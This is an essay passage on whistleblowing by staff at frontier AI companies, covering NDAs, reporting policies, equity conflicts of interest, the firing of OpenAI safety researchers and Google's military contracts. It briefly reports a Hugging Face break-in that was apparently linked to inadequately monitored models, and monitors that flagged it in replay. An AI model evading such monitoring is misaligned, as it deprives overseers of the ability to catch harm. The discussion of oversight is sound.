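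Neither consideration seems strong enough to justify keeping the virus result from a regulator, because the people a virus might kill never agreed to her silence. But the promise should affect how she breaks it. She can leave out the dangerous details and go to a regulator before a newspaper. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) treats media disclosure as the kind that raises the most ethical questions. Where it's safe, she can also tell her manager first and leave out her colleagues' names.

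Novakovic notes that whistleblowing can harm those colleagues by putting them out of work and damaging their trust in one another. AI researchers can usually find new jobs, but the loss of trust could be dangerous if it led Maya's teammates to stop writing down their doubts. These risks are a reason not to leak over every disagreement, and to agree on a reporting channel beforehand so that nobody feels ambushed when she uses it.

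Loyalty to colleagues differs from loyalty to the company. Some of Maya's teammates may share her fears and be relieved that someone spoke up.

Tom's promise of confidentiality hardly matters, because he has no secret to reveal. Only a non-disparagement agreement would stop him from calling the project reckless, and that promise carries much less weight than confidentiality against the public's interest in hearing him.

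### Reporting as part of the job

De George and Davis both imagine an employee deciding on her own whether to speak. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, contrast such extraordinary individual acts with a more ordinary practice in which members of an organisation answer to each other for their work and routinely report failures. Their *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that whistleblowing is a duty as an institutional practice, while an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty.

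Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that an organisation is a system of connected roles that works only if people perform them properly, so misconduct in one role threatens the whole. Reporting it allows the organisation to correct itself. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, Bocchiola and Ceva call such reporting part of an "ethics of office".

This describes Maya's situation well. The company employs her to find dangerous behaviour, so if her manager suppresses the virus result, taking it to the board is part of her job. A company that pays someone to inspect fire alarms can't reasonably punish her for reporting a broken one, and Maya isn't asking for a favour if she wants the same assurance that she won't be punished for reporting what she finds.

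Tom gets less from the theory. His role is to make models more capable, and everyone around him is doing the same thing competently. A company that trains a larger model is working as its managers intended. Tom might appeal to the company's founding purpose. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that OpenAI, for instance, began as a nonprofit lab devoted to developing AI safely. A reckless race would therefore be a failure by OpenAI's own standards. But the directors will probably say they are pursuing the same mission and Tom misunderstands it.

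Jing objects that the theory is too idealistic, because it relies on organisations that are already transparent and where wrongdoing is rare. The theory won't work in a secretive organisation whose leaders are responsible for the wrongdoing. Frontier AI developers fall somewhere in between, since they publish safety reports but keep most of what they know to themselves.

*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* makes two further objections to a related theory that Ceva developed with the philosopher Ferretti. The first is that disclosure should remain a last resort, and the second is that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist wrongdoing and so in their responsibility. The second is plainly right about AI companies. A head of safety who can delay a release has a much stronger duty to object than a tester who joined last month.

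### Why not just speak?

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the Right to Warn signatories had their priorities wrong. In *The Open Letter*, he compared them with the rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who stand up one by one and claim their leader's name, expecting to die for it. He asked what the AI staff had to lose, answered "Everything? Sure", and suggested that such clever people could write books or find other work.

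Some people who fear extinction should take this argument seriously. If a warning would save 8,000 lives on average, giving up a well-paid career is a small sacrifice by comparison. But Hammond asked staff to accept a fairly certain loss for an unknown and perhaps negligible chance of helping. He also overlooked the risks that some of them, such as Kokotajlo, had already taken.

The losses can be far worse than a change of career. Jeff Morris exposed financial planners at an Australian bank who were giving elderly customers ruinous advice. Novakovic reports that the bank fired him, his family left him under the financial strain, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines thirty whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered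 retaliation, and 43% to 57% harmed their career prospects. Four received death threats.

The people in this sample were famous and had succeeded in drawing attention to a wrong, so the percentages may not apply to an obscure engineer who sends a report to a regulator. The sample also leaves out everyone who was too frightened to speak. Still, even among those who eventually spoke, fear of retaliation had held back more than 40%.

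The bigger problem with Hammond's advice is that very few people will follow it. Perhaps Tom ought to accept ruin, but the public needs a system that works even if he doesn't. Suppose five people know about a dangerous test result, and each has a 1% chance of speaking up if it means ruin. The chance that anyone speaks up is about 5%. If protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance that someone speaks up rises to 41%. If 500 people knew, somebody would almost certainly speak up even without protection. These figures are invented, and colleagues don't decide independently, but protection still matters most when only a small team knows about a danger, which is usually the case when an alarming test result first appears.

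### Contracts instead of dangers?

Hammond expected the 2024 letter to explain the dangers of AI, such as misinformation and loss of control, and was baffled to find it mostly about agreements. Platformer was more sympathetic, but warned that anyone looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

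The signatories had briefly named the dangers Hammond mentions. Giving more detail would often have meant breaking the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about, and Platformer accepted that this might explain why the charges had so little detail. The public already had general warnings but lacked evidence from inside the companies, and the four principles were a way to get some.

That reply is incomplete. On the day the letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. He showed that a former insider could say a great deal. Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or explain what safe development would look like. An NDA doesn't prevent anyone from describing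 what safe development would look like, and the signatories could have strengthened their case by trying.

### Does protection make it easier to carry on?

A right to warn might ease Tom's conscience more than it should. He could publish a serious warning once a year, feel that he had done his duty, and return to training models. His company could also point to its whistleblower hotline when recruiting idealistic people who might otherwise have stayed away.

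That could well happen, and on Davis's theory Tom would be fooling himself, because a warning doesn't end his contribution. But denying him protection probably wouldn't make him resign. He would more likely keep building and say nothing, and the public wouldn't get the warning either.

Protecting only people who leave would be a poor way to avoid the problem, because their knowledge would soon be out of date. A researcher who resigns in January can't describe a model that her old team tests in June, and with AI improving this quickly, a regulator needs the June result. She would also have to give up her job before she could warn anyone, so the rule would bring back much of the harm that protection is supposed to prevent.

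Experience in other fields suggests that the public would lose many warnings if only people who took no part in the wrongdoing could give them. At least 90% of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied were insiders, and between 20% and 33% were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits find 16.5%.

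Some sceptics think protection is the wrong thing to ask for because it fails so often. *Don't Blow the Whistle!*, a chapter by Brian Martin, who studies whistleblowing, argues that open disclosure to the authorities is usually disastrous for the whistleblower and the cause, and that hoping for better laws distracts people from more promising options, especially anonymous leaking. Leaking would let Maya keep her job and go on watching, but it would do little to hide her identity if only five people knew the result. A journalist might also have trouble judging a document without talking to the person who wrote it.

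Boot puts part of the burden on institutions, arguing that government agencies ought to let their staff dissent internally in a meaningful way and without consequences. It seems fair to ask the same of companies whose mistakes could kill people outside the company. This also answers Hammond quite well, because employers have a duty not to make speaking ruinous for their staff, although staff may have a duty to speak.

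### What staff are asking for

One request, dating from the 2024 letter, is for an exception to NDAs for risk-related information. Maya could then report her virus result without the dangerous details. The exception would do little for Tom, who has no result to reveal but needs the freedom to criticise.

Staff also want anonymous channels to boards and regulators. Ganz and Koch recommend that a company's channel be accountable to its board and independent of its executives and lawyers, since the lawyers' job is to protect the company. They also want the agencies that receive reports to have enough technical expertise to understand them, since a regulator without it might file Maya's test away unread.

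Reporting internally can be risky. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. This is partly because most whistleblowers start there, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021. A company also can't easily punish someone for going to the government if it doesn't know they did. But the figures still make De George's advice to try every internal channel first seem riskier than it sounds, unless the channel is truly anonymous.

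AIWI runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It might suit Tom better than any hotline. Before deciding what to do, he could find out whether an impartial specialist shared his worry, which is roughly what De George's fourth condition requires.

### Published whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Its *AI Companies* asked for the full policies, including who is protected, what they can report, how the company investigates and when staff can take a concern outside the company. A published policy lets applicants compare employers before signing anything, and lets outside experts find weaknesses before an employee is harmed by them. *Call on AI Companies* found from interviews that many insiders didn't know, understand or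 trust their company's reporting channels.

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and had replaced it with a thirteen-page one by January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI developer. The new policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples that include unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within thirty, so Maya would at least know when to expect an answer. But the policy doesn't explain how she could appeal that answer, or whether she could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate where it goes beyond what the law already requires.

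In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the officer in charge of those rules, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about him go to the company's president. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor how well the system works, which no other frontier AI developer had made. The policy's weakness is that Anthropic writes the rules, so Tom has no breach to report if he thinks the rules themselves allow too much.

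When AIWI reviewed OpenAI's new policy in January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still hadn't published theirs. Transformer reported that at least one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, though AIWI's founder wouldn't name it. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. A company can reasonably prefer its own policy to a badly drafted law, but it can rewrite that policy at any time, and employees most need protection when their employer no longer wants to give it.

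### The right to refuse

Google DeepMind staff in London have made demands that would affect Tom's actual work. Nolan (2026) described their campaign in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* in May 2026, a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore an old pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds.

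On Davis's theory, a right to refuse would add what the right to warn lacks, because Tom could object to a training run and also decline to work on it, so his conduct would match his warning. British doctors have had a similar right to refuse to take part in abortions since the 1960s, except in emergencies.

The comparison also shows where the right would be hard to apply. A doctor who refuses to perform abortions can still do most kinds of medicine. A DeepMind engineer who won't work on military contracts can probably find plenty of other projects there. But if Tom objects to training large models at all, a company that trains large models may have nothing left for him to do. A right to refuse wouldn't oblige the company to pay him for doing no work, but it could give him a fair chance to move to safety work.

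### Bargaining alone or together

A well-known recruit can sometimes negotiate good terms alone, as Carlsmith did over his public writing. An ordinary applicant who asks for an exception to her NDA may worry that she will look like a future leaker, and the company can easily hire someone who doesn't ask. If every contract contains the exception, nobody has to single herself out by asking for it.

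Staff also have more leverage when they act together. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned, the company abandoned the contract. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position. The DeepMind campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. That would hurt Google far more than one engineer's refusal.

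The campaign's support is hard to judge. In the May ballot, 98% backed the bid for recognition, but only members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted, and the company pointed out that its staff as a whole hadn't. The demands focus mainly on military contracts. Colleagues who care more about extinction might like the ethics body and the right to refuse, but they can't assume a union would put their fears first.

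Staff don't always use their collective power to slow a company down. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned within days. Platformer observed that the company's commercial prospects had made their equity worth millions. If Tom had been there and thought the board was right, he would have needed protection that didn't depend on his colleagues' agreement.

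## Can the public trust warnings from people paid to build the system?

The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return had a large financial stake in the company, and many of the people who now warn about AI also have money at stake. Listeners draw opposite conclusions from this. Some suspect that staff play down the danger because their shares would fall if the public or the government became alarmed. Others suspect that staff exaggerate it because buyers are drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to take over the world.

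These suspicions call for opposite corrections. People should trust a shareholder's warnings more if frightening talk lowers the share price, because he is then speaking against his own interest, and less if it raises the price.

### How much money is at stake?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies that price by the 2.8 billion shares covered by staff options and stock units. The total averages about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

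The typical employee has much less than that. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that staff must pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options. They will also owe tax. A few early hires pull the average up, too. Cameron cites estimates that 600 people hold more than $100 million and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, which leaves at least 2,500 with $10 million or less. If the price fell 10%, someone with $10 million in shares would still lose $1 million, nearly two years of an Anthropic engineer's median pay.

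Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and must wait until the company reports its 2026 results to sell another 35%, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The listing therefore gives staff a strong reason to protect the share price this winter. By the summer, an engineer who has sold $4 million of stock will find it much easier to resign and speak out.

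One engineer's warning probably won't move the share price of a company this size. The conflict of interest is stronger for people who make decisions. A safety lead with $100 million in shares who recommends delaying a major model could lose $10 million if the share price falls 10% in response.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some former staff doubt Anthropic's safety culture will survive this. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Anthropic's managers seem to worry about people who join for the money. They ask job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*), though any candidate can guess the right answer.

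Many shareholders plan to give much of the money away. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They would still keep about $4 billion each. The company also matches employees' gifts of equity. One employee has written that the company adds three shares for each one that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one share for each one that later staff give, on up to a quarter.

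This is generous, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose an early employee pledges half of her $10 million. With the match, charities get $20 million and she keeps $5 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. She has less selfish reason to protect the price than before, but if she cares about those charities, she has more moral reason to protect it.

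### Should safety staff own shares?

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader thought that anyone helping to shape Claude's behaviour should first make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they concluded that a model was unsafe to train further or release.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Owning shares might bias his judgment of the danger, or he might judge it correctly and still want whatever made him richer. He wrote that refusing the shares would do much to solve both problems. But people can also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

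He decided to accept the equity for now. He could donate a lot of it, but he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and money for his family and perhaps for children. He said that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. If his role or the state of AI changed, he might give the shares up. But giving them up gets harder as they gain value, and they have gained a great deal since.

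He also asked what rule would be best for everyone. A company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as their colleagues' packages. That seems the best idea in the discussion because it removes most of the conflict without making safety work less attractive. If safety staff refused their equity instead, they would take an enormous pay cut, and some strong researchers would choose capabilities work.

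Another Anthropic employee thought the worry was overblown in his own case. He had argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about his shares at the time. He thought his friends, his status and his secure job distorted his views far more than his shares did. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. He accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him.

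Owning shares in an AI company can bias an engineer's judgment about risk, especially because the evidence is so ambiguous. He rarely has to choose between his shares and preventing an obvious catastrophe. He has to decide whether an odd test result justifies another month of work, and either answer can seem reasonable. His friendships at work can also influence him, and he would still have those if he gave up his shares.

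One commenter suggested that an employee who owns shares might find it easier to persuade colleagues to heed a warning, because he could tell them that a delay would hurt his equity as well as theirs. But the commenter thought it better to have no stake when talking to the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in the company's interest.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* likens a company that warns of extinction before a share sale to Taco Bell announcing that its new burrito will demolish customers' intestines. The comparison makes the theory that such warnings are marketing look silly, but it misses why people believe it. A model that could take over the internet is probably also very good at programming, so a warning about its danger can attract buyers in a way that a warning about a burrito would not.

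In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball made a subtler version of the charge. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people can't understand. In this myth, the danger makes the men look more impressive, since only a genius could build something so terrible. Ball writes that the technology companies have told the story so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves", so he doesn't think they are simply lying.

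The best reply starts with the history, some of which Ball supplies himself: people feared AI before companies were selling it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI repeatedly, though neither was selling a chatbot. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product, as Nolan notes.

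Anthropic has also told investors in its IPO filing that its views on safety could hurt it. The possible consequences it lists include investigations, selective regulation and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic also warned in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

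That evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. American companies must disclose risks when they sell shares to the public, and their lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones because investors may sue over an omission. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors. Investors still gave it $81.3 billion. The warnings may have lost Anthropic political allies without deterring many investors.

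None of this fully answers Ball. If Anthropic's staff believed in the danger before they had anything to sell, they probably aren't making it up, but they could still have brought a mistaken belief to the company. Newport similarly blames the companies' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. Listeners therefore have to ask both whether the staff mean what they say and whether they are right.

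### What a sacrifice tells a listener

A sacrifice helps show that a warning is sincere because it is a costly signal, an action people would be unlikely to take unless they meant it. Kokotajlo risked his equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, since he couldn't have known that the company would let him keep it, and Coxon gave up his job.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this should make. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's next model is seriously unsafe. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe. The warning rates below are invented.

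| Who warns | Share of unsafe models they warn about | Share of safe models they warn about | True and false warnings | Chance that the model is unsafe, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who keeps his shares | 30% | 15% | 30 true, 135 false | 18% |
| Employee who gives up her shares to speak | 6% | 1% | 6 true, 9 false | 40% |
| Outsider with less information | 30% | 20% | 30 true, 180 false | 14% |

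The last column is the number of true warnings divided by all warnings. For the employee who keeps his shares, that is 30 out of 165, so the listener should raise their estimate of the danger from 10% to 18%. Few people would give up a fortune even over a real danger, but far fewer would do it over a danger they didn't believe in, so a warning from the employee who gives up his shares should raise the estimate to 40%. The outsider has no shares to protect, but she can't see the model, and she warns about safe models almost as often as unsafe ones.

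These results depend heavily on what the listener believes about motives. Suppose he thinks that warnings hurt the share price, so employees who keep their shares warn about only 20% of unsafe models and 4% of safe ones. That gives 20 true warnings and 36 false ones, so after a warning he should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 36%, almost as high as if the warning had come from the employee who made the sacrifice.

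Now suppose Ball is right, and staff sincerely share a mistaken picture of the danger. Employees might then give up their shares to warn about 4% of the safe models instead of 1%. Their 6 true warnings would come with 36 false ones, so the listener should raise the estimated chance of danger only to 14%. Giving up money is much better evidence that a person is sincere than that she is right. Ten warnings from one team also count for much less than ten from people who reached their views separately.

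### What protection does to the signal

If staff can speak without losing their shares or their jobs, more of them will speak, but listeners will learn less from each warning. Suppose employees who once had to give up their shares to speak now warn about 40 of 100 unsafe models and 90 of 900 safe ones. The chance that a given warning is right falls from 40% to 31%, but staff now identify 40 unsafe models instead of six.

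Protection also makes silence more informative. When speaking out costs a fortune, most people would keep quiet whatever they knew, so a listener learns almost nothing from their silence. In this example, a listener who hears no warning should lower his estimate from 10% to only about 9.5% without protection, but to about 7% with it.

The value of protecting employees who give warnings depends mostly on what happens after a warning. If a regulator investigates every warning, protection leads to 115 more investigations and 34 more unsafe models found. At $1 million per investigation, finding each additional unsafe model costs about $3.4 million, which is cheap if one such model could kill thousands of people.

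But suppose the regulator has staff for only 15 investigations. Before protection, it could check every warning and find six unsafe models. Afterwards, if it picked 15 of the 130 warnings at random, it would expect to find between four and five. Protection could therefore make things slightly worse unless the government also pays for people to sort and investigate the warnings.

The trade looks least attractive for warnings that nobody can check, such as Tom's general fear that his company will lose control of a future model. Even then, protecting Tom from punishment by his employer takes away less than it seems to, because he can still show that he is serious by resigning or giving away his shares.

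Leaving staff unprotected to show the public who is brave enough to speak up would also be a poor test. An early employee with $100 million can afford to lose her job, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on his employer may not be able to, even if he knows more about the danger.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker

Maya can make her virus result believable without giving up anything. She can send a regulator the test record, and the regulator can ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test. Suppose the evaluator confirms 90% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. Of the 165 warnings from employees who kept their shares, the evaluator would confirm 27 true ones and about seven false ones. About 80% of the confirmed warnings would therefore be true, twice the rate for unchecked warnings from employees who gave up their shares.

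This also partly answers Ball, because an evaluator who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can still run the test and see whether the model helps. Documents can mislead if the sender leaves out the reassuring ones, so the regulator should ask the company for the rest.

The evaluator must also be independent, and Anthropic's wealth may make independent evaluators harder to find. Some of its employees' donations could go to AI safety through Coefficient Giving, the funder that employed Carlsmith when it was called Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. An outside group that relied on such gifts would have its own reason to want Anthropic's shares to hold their value. It should at least publish who pays for its work.

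Evaluators cannot test Hubinger's estimate of the risk over the next decade in this way, because it concerns systems nobody has built. Staff could still make their forecasts easier to judge by publishing dated predictions about what models will do in the next six months and which safety methods will fail. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A public list would let readers check whether he is right about the people now giving the warnings.

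## What happened to staff who spoke out, and to those who left?

An employee who thinks her company is heading for disaster can leave, or stay and try to change its course. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how organisations learn that they are failing.

When employees leave, managers can tell that something is wrong, but not what. If Tom resigns without giving a reason, his manager may assume that a rival offered him more money. Employees who speak up give managers more information, but managers can ignore them. Hirschman argued that managers pay more attention when the person complaining might leave. An engineer who asks for a training run to be delayed is more persuasive if the company would struggle without her and knows that she has another offer.

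If leaving is too easy, though, voice can fade. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had moved their goods to the lorries, so few were left to complain, and the state covered the railways' losses. Similarly, if the staff who worry most about safety all resign, an AI company could lose its best internal critics and hire replacements for as long as investors keep paying.

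Exit also does less for a frightened AI researcher than for an unhappy customer. A customer who changes baker no longer has to eat the bad bread, but a model that could kill everyone would still endanger Tom if he retired to a Scottish island. Hirschman saw that people in such organisations have a reason to stay and prevent something worse. But he distrusted that reason, because officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War had used it to justify staying in government and keeping quiet in public. Someone in their position could instead resign openly and keep arguing from outside.

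### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the third, Jasmine Wang, as a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October.

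OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The company also called the matter a breach of trust and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

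The three researchers say the company gave each of them a different reason. Korbak said it told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

Balesni had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. His account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support AI whistleblowers and openly side with the researchers.

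All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. It urged the company to keep its advanced models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to cut METR's access. They also said the company's messages about the dismissal had left current staff afraid to speak.

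More details came out later that month. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly looked through the researchers' own phones and found that Signal, a messaging app, was automatically deleting their conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about security, since the authorities had just arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

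Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because many people use them just to avoid keeping records. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can easily show whether they contained a secret.

Both sides might be sincere, because some facts about a model's safety are also facts about its design. The researchers denied, for example, that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, whose story was about a secret technique behind the model. If a researcher told an outside expert why a technique made a model harder to monitor, he might think he was discussing safety while his employer thought he was giving away one of its best ideas. Maya's virus result is easy to separate from her company's method of filtering data, but it would be much harder to separate this safety concern from the technique that caused it.

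The law might not help the three much even if their account is right. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't mention conversations with outside experts. Korbak has the best answer to this, because OpenAI had made talking to METR part of his work.

Koch and his co-authors stress the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. The timing makes OpenAI look bad, but it isn't evidence of what the three researchers did.

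On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

Whichever side is right, the dismissals could silence other staff. A colleague thinking of calling METR knows that three people with close contacts in outside safety groups lost their jobs, but not exactly which rule they broke. OpenAI could still tell its staff plainly what they may discuss and with whom, even if it has good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case.

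### Warnings that managers heard and didn't follow

The Democrats' letter also describes a warning that turned out to be right. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the planned release dates. The Democrats cite The New York Times for this and add that OpenAI left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

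This is a better test than the dismissals of whether raising concerns internally works, because nobody claims that the two employees leaked anything. They told the people who could fix the problem while there was still time, and the company put the schedule first even though it had every reason to avoid a public disaster.

Better monitoring might well have helped. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. A replay is an easier test than live monitoring, because engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what kind of accident to look for. But 30 hours is long enough that even a much worse monitor might have given someone a chance to intervene.

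An earlier case shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired the head of its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

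Outsiders can't settle that dispute from two statements. An employee who objects to a product can also be guilty of misconduct, and a company that wants to get rid of a critic can look for misconduct until it finds some. American courts ask what the employer would have done if the employee had kept quiet. They can order a company to hand over its emails and compare how it treated other people accused of the same misconduct. Newspaper readers have none of this evidence, so they should be slow to count the case for either side.

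### Google's two letters about military work

Google staff have objected to military contracts as a group, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the problem as one difficult employee. The petition that helped to end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018 had about 4,000 signatures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The project used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The petition is the clearest success for staff protest at a large AI company, and the resignations that came with it made the threat that more staff would leave believable.

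In 2026 staff wrote another letter, asking Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure nobody used its AI for inhumane or extremely harmful purposes. About twenty directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed the letter openly. Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon anyway.

Sofia Liguori, then still at Google DeepMind, said the company had responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she told Bloomberg. She resigned that October.

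The layoffs that had weakened Google's staff since 2018 may explain part of the difference. The Pentagon had also made refusal much riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's managers could therefore see what might happen to them if they refused. They could also tell themselves, with some reason, that the Pentagon would get its AI from someone else.

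In 2018 Google gave way to a staff petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Other contractors, notably Palantir, carried the project on after Google left. So the petition kept Google's staff out of work they thought wrong, which matters a good deal if the objection is complicity, but it did much less to stop the military from using AI this way. A campaign to slow down the most advanced models would face the same problem if one company gave way to its staff and its rivals didn't. The problem would be smaller if few rivals could do the work as well.

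### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the Pentagon contract from inside. He first objected to Google selling cloud services to the parts of the Department of Homeland Security whose officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. As he explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he then broadened his campaign to try to prevent a military deal with no restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Google's AI.

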